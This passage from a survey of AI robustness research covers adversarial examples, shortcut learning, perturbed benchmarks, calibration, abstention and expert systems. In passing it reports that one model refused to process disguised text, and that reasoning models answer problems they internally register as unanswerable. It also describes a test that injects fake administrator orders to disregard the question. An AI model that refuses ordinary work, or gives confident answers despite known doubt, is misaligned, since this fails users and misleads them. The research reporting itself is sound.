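The pixelated pictures are the clearest evidence of underspecification. Copies that scored almost the same on the ordinary test differed by several points on these pictures, and a copy's ordinary score did little to predict its pixelated score. The evidence from ObjectNet is weaker. Two copies gave different answers for 50.9% of its pictures, compared with 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures in the same categories. But the network got three-quarters of its ObjectNet answers wrong, and two copies can disagree by giving different wrong answers. The copies were also nearly equal in accuracy, so choosing the best of the 50 would have done almost nothing to reduce the drop on ObjectNet.

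D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera not used in the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these pictures than on the standard test. Two copies gave about equally accurate probabilities with the four familiar cameras, but their accuracy clearly differed with the new one. A clinic could therefore replace its network with a retrained copy that has the same test score but behaves differently with the clinic's own camera.

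Researchers still use these tests on newer models. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses 15 image collections, including the rebuilt ImageNet test, to evaluate models that learn from pictures paired with text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of such models, warns that strong ones may still perform much worse on medical images or on pictures with unusual lighting or viewpoints.

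Other recent work examines whether classifiers can at least detect that a picture is unfamiliar. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compares methods for training on data with many wrong labels, and finds that several produce classifiers with similar accuracy but very different ability to detect unfamiliar pictures. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) finds that detection improves with ImageNet accuracy only up to about 76%, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50. Above that level, the two are almost uncorrelated (−0.08).

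## Familiar tasks altered on purpose

The new ImageNet pictures differed from the old ones in several ways at once, so researchers had to work out afterwards which difference had lowered the scores. They can avoid some of this trouble by changing one thing about an item that a system already handles well. A reliable system gives the same answer when the change should not affect it, such as a new name in an arithmetic problem, and a different answer when the change should, such as swapping the buyer and the seller. A system can easily pass either test alone for a bad reason. One that gives the same answer to everything passes the first kind, which is why Li and colleagues paired each question like the car wash one with an edited version that had the opposite answer.

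### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network mislabel it. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

The search borrows its method from training, in which an algorithm decides how to adjust each weight by calculating how the error would change if that weight went up slightly. These slopes make up the gradient. Szegedy and colleagues kept the weights fixed and moved the pixels instead. Given a picture *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the change *r* that makes this sum as small as possible:

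*c*|*r*| + error(*x* + *r*, *l*)

The first term penalises large changes to the picture, and the error term is small when the network gives the wrong label *l*. The number *c* sets the balance between the two, and the researchers tuned it to find the smallest change that still produced *l*.

For every picture and network they tested, researchers found a small change that made the network misclassify the picture. For AlexNet, the change averaged 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which people can hardly see. Random changes were far less harmful. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise 16 times as large left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hard for a person to read.

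A simple linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose its score is the sum of 784 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.5 or −0.5. Someone who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower the others by 0.01, which raises the score by 784 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 3.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only √784 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.14. The deliberate change has 28 times the effect, though neither is visible. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have this weakness, which many people had attributed to deep networks.

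Adversarial examples can fool networks other than the one they were made for, so they are not just an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues made pictures to fool one digit-recognition network, and the same pictures fooled a smaller, separately trained network 20% of the time. Somewhat larger random noise never fooled it. Pictures made to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one only 7% of the time, so the two networks share only some of their weak spots.

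These failures are as abrupt as any in the literature on brittleness, and they occur on images that differ only slightly from ones the network classifies correctly. They matter a great deal when someone has a motive to deceive the system. But finding them takes a deliberate search, so they are poor evidence of how often the system fails by accident.

### Texture, shape and shortcuts

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) visibly altered pictures with an algorithm that repaints one picture with the texture of another, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 such pictures to people and four networks, and counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers, compared with 22.1% for the ResNet-50 network. The other three networks ranged from 17.2%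 to 42.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape 81% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training. A network trained on both sets, and then again on the ordinary photographs alone, reached 76.7%. The design of the network had not changed, so the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures.

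A rule such as "grey wrinkled skin means elephant" is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler example, a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to go by position, and when the positions changed it did no better than guessing. Position, shape and the number of white pixels all fitted the training pictures, so the pictures did not show which rule the researchers intended. A test set with the same arrangement could not have shown which rule the network had learned. Some rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze were also using a shortcut, the smell of the paint.

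It is now unclear whether texture is the networks' main shortcut. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the repainted pictures contained more than texture, because a pattern made of many bottles also contains bottle shapes. The pattern covered the background too, which gave it more weight. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

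Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. When they smoothed away texture, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. But by their measurements, their smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while the shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape, so comparing the 80% with the 28% is unfair. The gap between the network's 28% and people's 76% is better evidence, because both were tested on the same shuffled pictures. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%, which closes most of that gap.

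Models that combine vision and language go by shape more often than the early networks did. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that they chose shape over texture in about 53% to 74% of cases when asked about pictures in which the two conflict. These percentages deserve little weight, though. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points out that many of the repainted pictures are hard for both people and machines to recognise, and that a ratio hides this. A model that recognises 10 shapes and 10 textures in 100 pictures has the same ratio as one that recognises 45 of each.

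### Word overlap in place of inference

Language systems can also take shortcuts. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second must be true if the first is. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems were only checking whether every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. Among the pairs with full overlap in MNLI, the standard training collection, this rule is right for 2,158 and wrong for only 261.

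One of their examples changes only the order of the words in the premise:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? | Answer from word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes | Yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | No | Yes |

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from templates like these and called the collection HANS. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the pairs. They trained BERT, a leading language network of the time, on MNLI and then tested it on HANS. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test.

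| How the hypothesis reuses the premise | BERT's accuracy when it follows | BERT's accuracy when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, rearranged or with gaps | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% in every cell. On passive sentences like the pair about the judge and the actor, BERT was right whenever the hypothesis followed from the premise and wrong whenever it did not. Its average over all of HANS is 55%, which is close to chance, but the separate columns show that it was following a simple rule quite consistently.

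Other researchers had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so it probably had the grammatical information but had not learned to use it for this task. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's score on HANS rose to almost 100%. But BERT did not always generalize from the added pairs. In another trial, the team left out the passive pairs in which the hypothesis follows but kept those in which it does not, and BERT's accuracy on the omitted pairs dropped from 100% to zero. It had apparently replaced its old shortcut with a new one, answering "no" whenever the premise was passive.

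### Arithmetic with altered questions

Wu, Qiu and colleagues soon applied the same approach to large language models in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024). They used counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with an unfamiliar rule, such as arithmetic in base 9. In base 9, 45 + 37 is 83 rather than 82, because the units add up to twelve, which is one nine with three left over. The models did worse on these versions than on the usual ones. But base 9 is harder for people too, since they have practised base 10 for years. To separate recitation from ordinary lack of practice, a researcher would need people's scores on both versions, or a second model trained on plenty of base 9 for a comparison like the one in Gildea's parsing experiments.

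*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, varied how common the right answer was. Suppose a code replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whether the hidden sentence is ordinary or odd, so a system that follows the steps should do equally well on both. But the team found that the probability of the text strongly affected how well language models did. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that the test covered only decoding, not reasoning about the decoded text.

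The best-known experiment of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues. They turned 100 grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a public collection, into templates and produced 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. All 25 models did somewhat worse on the variants, and the team concluded that language models lacked genuine reasoning. In a further version, adding a clause that looked relevant but was not lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

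The conclusion about names and numbers has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models. The 5,000 variants come from only 100 templates, so they are not independent questions. There are also few originals, and a model that is right 85% of the time will often score 3 or 4 points higher or lower on 100 questions by luck. After accounting for the templates, Długosz and colleagues found a statistically significant change in only 8 of the 20 models. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. When they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

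They then had the eight models write a short program for each problem and let a computer do the calculation. The effect of larger numbers disappeared. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the difference between originals and variants disappeared too, which suggests that it could set up the altered problems but made mistakes in the arithmetic. For two other models, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation for the difference than patterns learned from the training data. The other 12 models may also have been affected, but too slightly to detect with 100 templates. All 20 models are fairly old and small.

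*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) tested newer models on the same 100 problems. A language model produced altered versions at up to five levels of severity, and automatic checks discarded those that had changed the meaning, leaving 4,473 tests. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, weighted toward versions that changed more of the text.

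| Model | Unaltered | Reworded | Typing errors | Irrelevant sentences | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 47.2 | 72.9 | 56.1 |

Irrelevant sentences hardly affected o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 21 points. Golsefid's added sentences may be easier to ignore than the clauses used in the earlier experiment, so this is not an exact repeat. Still, the results make it hard to argue that irrelevant material causes language models in general to fail.

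All four models did worse when Golsefid added conflicting instructions, such as an order, supposedly from an administrator, to disregard the question. How much of this is failure is debatable, because the scoring accepts only the answer to the original problem, and a person who received such a message might also wonder which part to obey.

Golsefid also changed some problems so that they had no answer. The models detected missing essential information 92% to 95% of the time. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, three of the four detected it in only 7% or 8% of cases and otherwise carried on calculating. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, detected it in 47%. Every model had to give a final number in a fixed format, which may have made them less likely to report a problem. Golsefid did not run the same problems without that requirement.

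### Programs with new inputs

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested whether models can predict the output of a short computer program. CRUXEval, a published collection, contains several hundred such programs, each with one input. For instance, if a program adds the letter "a" to the end of any text, the input "x9j" gives "x9ja". The researchers generated ten new inputs for each of 684 programs. Separately, they kept the original inputs and rewrote the programs without changing their behavior, by replacing one kind of loop with another or adding lines that never run. They also gave the variables unrelated names.

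| Model | Original | New inputs | Rewritten program | New variable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% | 98.4% |

On the new inputs, 11 smaller models with downloadable weights lost only about one point on average, though the best of them had scored 67% to begin with. GPT-5.2 lost almost 20 points, and it got all ten new inputs right for only 56% of the programs. If its mistakes had been spread randomly across the programs, that figure would have been about 10% (0.796¹⁰), so the mistakes were concentrated in particular programs.

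The gap between the original and new inputs disappeared when Spiess and colleagues added instructions to pay attention to data types and to possible errors in the program. GPT-5.2 then scored 76.2% on the original inputs, down 23 points, and 76.0% on the new ones, down less than 4. Something about the combination of the original inputs and the original wording had therefore been helping it. It may have partly memorised the published test, though Spiess and colleagues did not check this. If so, its earlier score of 99% was inflated, much like the pneumonia network's score when it could tell the hospitals apart, and its real ability on such programs was nearer 76%.

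Gemini 3 Pro may also have seen the published test, but it evidently did not need to have seen it to do the task. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default settings, which may allow different amounts of reasoning before an answer, so the settings may explain part of the difference between the models.

### When a drop shows pattern matching

Critics often conclude from such drops that a system is matching patterns instead of reasoning. Several replies are possible, and researchers can check each one.

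A model may do worse on an altered question because the question is harder. Golikov and colleagues took problems from a demanding American school mathematics competition and disguised the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing alternate lines from right to left. They explained nearly every disguise to the model. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the disguised text, which is not a failure of reasoning. Golikov and colleagues say that a person with pen and paper could decode every problem, but decoding is still extra work, and they counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its length limit before finishing. The right control would be to score the decoding separately from the mathematics. They instead gave models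 several undisguised problems in a row and scored only the last. The open models did worse as the number of earlier problems grew, so at least some of their weakness is not caused by the disguises.

An altered question may also be ambiguous. Some of the new inputs that Spiess and colleagues generated made the program stop with an error, and GPT-5.2 predicted the right error only 15% of the time. The researchers had asked for the program's output without mentioning errors. When they added a sentence and an example about errors, the figure rose to 81%. Stating the task more fully can help show whether a low score comes from the model's reasoning or from the instructions.

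Small drops in accuracy may be due to chance, which more questions or repeated trials would help rule out. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on samples of 100 questions with simulated typing errors. On questions about everyday physical situations, its accuracy fell from 95% to 79% when wrong keystrokes replaced some letters, a drop too large to be chance. On a set of yes-or-no questions with a milder kind of error, it fell from 88% to 87%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The study also reports that GPT-5.4's "thinking" mode lost more accuracy from wrong keystrokes than any other leading system tested, 14.7 points on average. That is surprising given o4-mini's steady score in Golsefid's tests, but the two studies used different questions and errors. Showing the garbled questions to people would establish whether they were still readable.

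Guessing can hide a drop or create an apparent gain. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) asked 16 models a series of questions about a scene in a picture, ending with one about what would follow if the scene were changed. Every model scored higher on this last question than on the one before, but giving the same answer every time would also have raised the score, from 27.5% to 41.4%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 37.7% to 47.4%, but its lead over this fixed answer shrank from 10.2 points to 6.0. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 increased their leads.

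Finally, people make mistakes on altered questions too, and only a human control can show whether they make the same mistakes as models. McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to 95 online workers, who averaged 76%. Similar workers had scored 92% on ordinary MNLI pairs, so accuracy on the new sentences was about 16 points lower for people and 29 points lower for BERT. Judging by these averages, more than half of BERT's drop might come from harder sentences. But the mistakes were quite different. The workers got 75% right when the hypothesis followed and 77% when it did not, while BERT got about 97% and 12%. Three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97%, so the sentences had clear answers for careful readers.

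## Tests of whether a system recognises its own limits

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. McCarthy's second complaint about expert systems was that they usually gave none. Researchers can test a system's warnings by measuring the share of its errors that come with one and the share of its correct answers that do. The second rate matters because a system that warns about every answer flags all its errors but saves its users no work.

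### A rule base that keeps a record of its cases

In 1996 Compton and colleagues tested a simple warning method for expert systems. For each path through the rules, the program records the values from earlier cases. For a number it keeps the lowest and highest, and for anything else it keeps a list. If a new case has any value outside the record, the program gives its conclusion and flags it for an expert to check. If the expert accepts the conclusion, the program widens the record. If not, the expert adds a rule, and the record for that rule starts with this case.

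Suppose a path ending in "hypothyroid" (an underactive thyroid) has so far handled only women, with levels of the hormone TSH between 10 and 60. The next patient on this path is a woman with a level of 80. The program answers "hypothyroid" and warns that 80 is new. The warning is needless, because a high TSH is a sign of the condition and a higher one only means a more severe case. The expert accepts the answer, and the range becomes 10 to 80. But the same check would catch the pregnant man, as long as the record included the patient's sex. The first male patient to reach the conclusion "pregnant" would set off a warning, even though nobody had written a rule about who can become pregnant.

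In an earlier trial, an expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand with these warnings turned on. The program flagged every error it made, but it also gave needless warnings in about 40% of cases. Many came from test results unrelated to the thyroid, and the expert could dismiss most of them on obvious grounds.

For larger trials, Compton and colleagues replaced the expert with a second program that had learned the right conclusions from the data. On 21,822 thyroid cases, the method gave no warning for 8% of errors when the simulated expert corrected every error. When the simulated expert corrected only the errors that the warnings revealed, as a busy expert might, the method gave no warning for 14% of errors and gave needless warnings in about 15% of cases. Errors occurred in only 2.8% of cases, so just 0.4% of cases had an error without a warning. The method missed 19% of errors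 in chess endgames and 28% in tic-tac-toe.

The misses happened because the program checks one value at a time. Nearly all of the 47 thyroid errors that Compton and colleagues examined by hand involved results close to normal. Several slightly abnormal results together can change the diagnosis, even when each one is within the range already seen. In tic-tac-toe, an X in one corner can't be interpreted without the other eight squares. Recording combinations of values would catch more errors but would probably also cause more needless warnings.

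Compton and colleagues credit the earlier trial's perfect record to its human expert, who wrote better rules than the simulated expert. The earlier program also had more values to check and warned far more often, which could explain part of the difference.

No check of this kind can cover something the program cannot represent. Rouse and Hammer, in *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, a report for NASA, give the example of an aircraft program that concludes that the landing gear has not locked, when the real fault may be in the indicator light's circuit. If the program has no model of that circuit, it will reach the wrong conclusion with full confidence, and every value it checks may be ordinary.

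Rouse and Hammer had a retired air force pilot watch a 37-minute simulated mission and criticise the displays chosen by the Pilot's Associate, a program for assisting fighter pilots. He exposed 22 problems, almost all of which concerned things outside the program's knowledge, such as the need to show where cooperating aircraft were. Only one was a badly chosen number, although the knowledge base contained thousands of numbers. One pilot and one mission are a small sample, but the result fits the idea of a knowledge cliff fairly well. It took a person to find these gaps, and Rouse and Hammer judged that a system able to monitor itself was "not yet feasible".

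### Confidence in deep networks

A deep network that classifies pictures attaches a probability to each answer, and a low probability could serve as a warning. This works only if the probabilities mean what they appear to mean. A network is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, 60% of the time when its confidence is 60%, and so on. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the group:

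calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a network labels 100 familiar pictures, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60%. If it gets 54 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 right, its calibration error is zero. Now suppose it labels 100 blurred pictures with the same confidence as before but gets only 36 and 20 right. The error is then

0.6 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.22

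Accuracy has dropped from 78% to 56%, and the user has no sign of it.

A low calibration error isn't enough to show that a system recognises its own limits. A network that classified 78% of familiar pictures correctly and gave every one 78% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help identify the 22% it got wrong.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on pictures distorted in 16 ways, at five strengths. Calibration got worse as the distortion increased, for every method they used. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of the calibration error across the distortions.

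| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Confidence rescaled on familiar pictures | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Rescaling adjusts a network's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar pictures that were not used in training. It helped here, but much less as the distortion grew. On ad-click data, rescaling made the probabilities worse once the researchers had scrambled some of the features.

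Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best on most tests. This is probably because their predictions differ more on unfamiliar pictures, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their 50 copies, and these differences lower the average confidence. Five networks gave most of the benefit but needed about five times as much computation as one.

These distorted pictures still belonged to categories that the networks had learned. A harder test uses cases for which no available answer is right. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in DNA from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, answers with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time, though the figure depends on how much of the mix is foreign DNA. MYCIN did better with an unlisted bacterium, but its task was easier because it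 only had to look up a name in a list.

Another approach is to train a separate model to estimate how probable a picture is, and to refuse any picture it rates as improbable. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles, and it rated photographs of house numbers as more probable, on average, than new CIFAR-10 pictures. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the new CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464, where a lower figure means a more probable picture.

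Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so the gap comes to about 3,300 bits per picture. On average, the model assigned a picture of a house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the probability of a picture of the kind it had been trained on. A filter that rejected low-probability pictures would therefore have rejected the horses and trucks before the house numbers.

Two other types of model trained on CIFAR-10 also rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 pictures. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this partly to how much the pixels vary in each collection. A model trained on house numbers did not rate the CIFAR-10 pictures as more probable, so a filter that works for one pair of collections may fail when the two are swapped. There are also theorems on when such detection is learnable at all.

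### Why language models guess

Early evidence on language models was fairly encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that, with a suitable prompt, a model could give a probability that its answer was right, and that larger models were better calibrated. But a model may have this ability without using it in ordinary conversation.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing always scores at least as well as declining.

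Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Guess, no penalty | Guess, penalty of 3 | "I don't know" |
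|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a passable answer containing a false statement.

The argument is sound as an account of incentives, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing they cause, because a developer can reward "I don't know" in training whatever the public tests do. Kalai and colleagues also show that some false answers start earlier, when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, a calibrated model at that stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They don't think such errors are inevitable in a finished system. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could avoid false statements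 by responding "I don't know" to everything else, but it would be as narrow as an expert system.

### Unanswerable and incomplete questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as written. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A model passed if it asked for the missing detail, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. Results for 20 models ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained hardly more often than the version with 8 billion. When models abstained, they were usually right to do so.

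Training models to reason made matters worse. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models that developers had built them from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average. This was true even of mathematics problems with essential information removed, although mathematics was what the extra training had improved. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but abstention stayed level or fell. (Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.)

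The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to decline it. Telling the models when to abstain helped in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, so part of the weakness was in what the models reported rather than in what they could detect. All these models are now old, and the language model that graded the answers agreed with people only 88% of the time.

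In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models with downloadable weights. They asked each of 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once without the detail that identified its subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When given the incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time, answered correctly 31.8% of the time, and answered wrongly 34.5% of the time. Correct answers were possible because some questions still contained strong clues.

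The models declined only 1.7% of the supposedly complete questions, and most of those did lack something, such as the options for a multiple-choice question. The models therefore almost never asked for clarification unnecessarily, but they failed to ask on many questions that needed it. When they answered an incomplete question, they mentioned the gap or stated an assumption only 5.7% of the time.

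The wording of the answers was also a poor guide to whether they were right. The models hedged, with phrases like "I think", in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Sadi and colleagues had told them to be concise and had turned their reasoning down or off, which may have discouraged both hedging and questions. The models Golsefid tested, by contrast, detected missing information in at least 92% of arithmetic problems, so the result depends heavily on the task.

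### Errors caught and false alarms

The thyroid program and the five language models have figures that can be set side by side, at least roughly.

| System and warning | Errors with a warning | Needless warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid rules, human expert | 100% | about 40% of all cases |
| Thyroid rules, simulated expert | 86% | about 15% of all cases |
| Chess rules, simulated expert | 81% | 7% of all cases |
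| Tic-tac-toe rules, simulated expert | 72% | 14% of all cases |
| Five language models, hedged wording | 24.7% | 11.1% of right answers |

System A in the earlier worked example made 27.5 mistakes in 100 cases when half of the cases were unfamiliar. At the rates of the simulated thyroid trial, about 4 of those mistakes would carry no warning, and the user would needlessly check about 11 right answers. At the language models' rates of hedging, about 21 mistakes would carry no warning, roughly five times as many, and the user would needlessly check about 8 right answers.

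How often a warning is justified also depends on how common errors are. Only about one in seven of the simulated thyroid program's warnings pointed to a real error, because the program made so few errors. The language models were wrong in 64% of their hedged answers, but also in 40% of their unhedged ones. People may start to ignore warnings that are usually needless, so the thyroid program's much better detection might be less useful in a busy laboratory than the table suggests.

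The comparison also favours the rules in some ways. Each thyroid case came as 32 named values, so it was possible to define exactly when a case was unlike anything seen before, and the simulated expert responded to every warning. Nobody asked the language models for a warning, and asking them directly for a probability might have separated right from wrong answers better than their choice of words did. The deep networks fall in between. A user can set a threshold on their numerical confidence, but a threshold chosen on familiar pictures becomes less reliable as the pictures change.

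## More knowledge and more data tried as a cure

A warning does not correct an error, so researchers have also tried to prevent errors, first by giving systems more knowledge and later by giving them more data. Either remedy can cover cases that used to be unfamiliar or make the system better at cases that are still unfamiliar. For example, adding Legionnaires' disease to MYCIN would have extended its coverage, whereas a program that could work out a treatment for a bacterium nobody had described to it would be generalising.

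An overall score can't distinguish wider coverage from better accuracy on unfamiliar cases. System A in the earlier worked example gets 95% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones right, or 72.5% overall when half the cases are unfamiliar. If its builders add enough knowledge to make half of the unfamiliar cases familiar, the score rises to 83.75%, but the system still gets half of the remaining unfamiliar cases wrong. The score rises to the same figure if they instead add no coverage but raise accuracy on unfamiliar cases from 50% to 72.5%.

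### The knowledge principle and the breadth hypothesis

Lenat and Feigenbaum started from what they called the knowledge principle: a program performs a complex task well mainly because of its specific knowledge about that task, not clever general reasoning. Their best illustration was Dendral, a Stanford program that works out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. For one compound with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, they list how many structures remained possible as Dendral used more knowledge.

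| Knowledge added | Structures still possible |
|---|---|
| Geometry alone | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules for reading a mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading a magnetic resonance spectrum | 1 |

The last step makes by far the largest proportional cut, from about a million structures to one. But its rules require a magnetic resonance spectrum of the sample, so the step adds a new measurement as well as new knowledge, and the example can't show how much the knowledge alone contributed.

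The breadth hypothesis holds that when specific knowledge runs out in an unexpected situation, a problem solver often has to fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with a distant field. For example, if somebody accidentally drilled a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people would realise that the machine could still cut large parts but that a small one might fall through. A typical scheduling program could not adapt, because it has no description of the base plate.

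Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed to supply the general knowledge by hand. They estimated that people know about a million things, and that a system would need between 20% and 50% of them. The work would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade.

### How Cyc was to reason by analogy

Lenat had already begun the work in 1984 with a project called Cyc at a research consortium in Texas. His staff went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence and wrote down what each author had assumed the reader already knew. One such assumption was that if a factory uses up coke to turn ore into metal, the coke and the ore must be worth less than the metal.

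Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, explain the use of analogy with the idea that medicine is a kind of warfare. Cyc stores each concept as a frame, a record with named slots for its properties. The analogy is a list of matching frames:

| Medicine | Warfare |
|---|---|
| Bacteria | Enemy soldiers |
| Infection | Invasion |
| Drugs | Weapons |
| Containment | Containment |

Cyc can then look for items on one side that have no partner on the other. Suppose that it has a slot for the drugs a bacterium is susceptible to, but no military equivalent. It proposes a new slot, "susceptible to weapons", and has to work out what sort of thing the slot describes. It does so by crossing to medicine, looking up the answer there and crossing back:

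analogue(susceptible to weapons) = susceptible to drugs
makes sense for(susceptible to drugs) = bacteria
analogue(bacteria) = enemy soldiers

The same procedure works on rules. If Cyc has a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within but no similar rule about medicine, it can generate a medical version and make most of the substitutions automatically.

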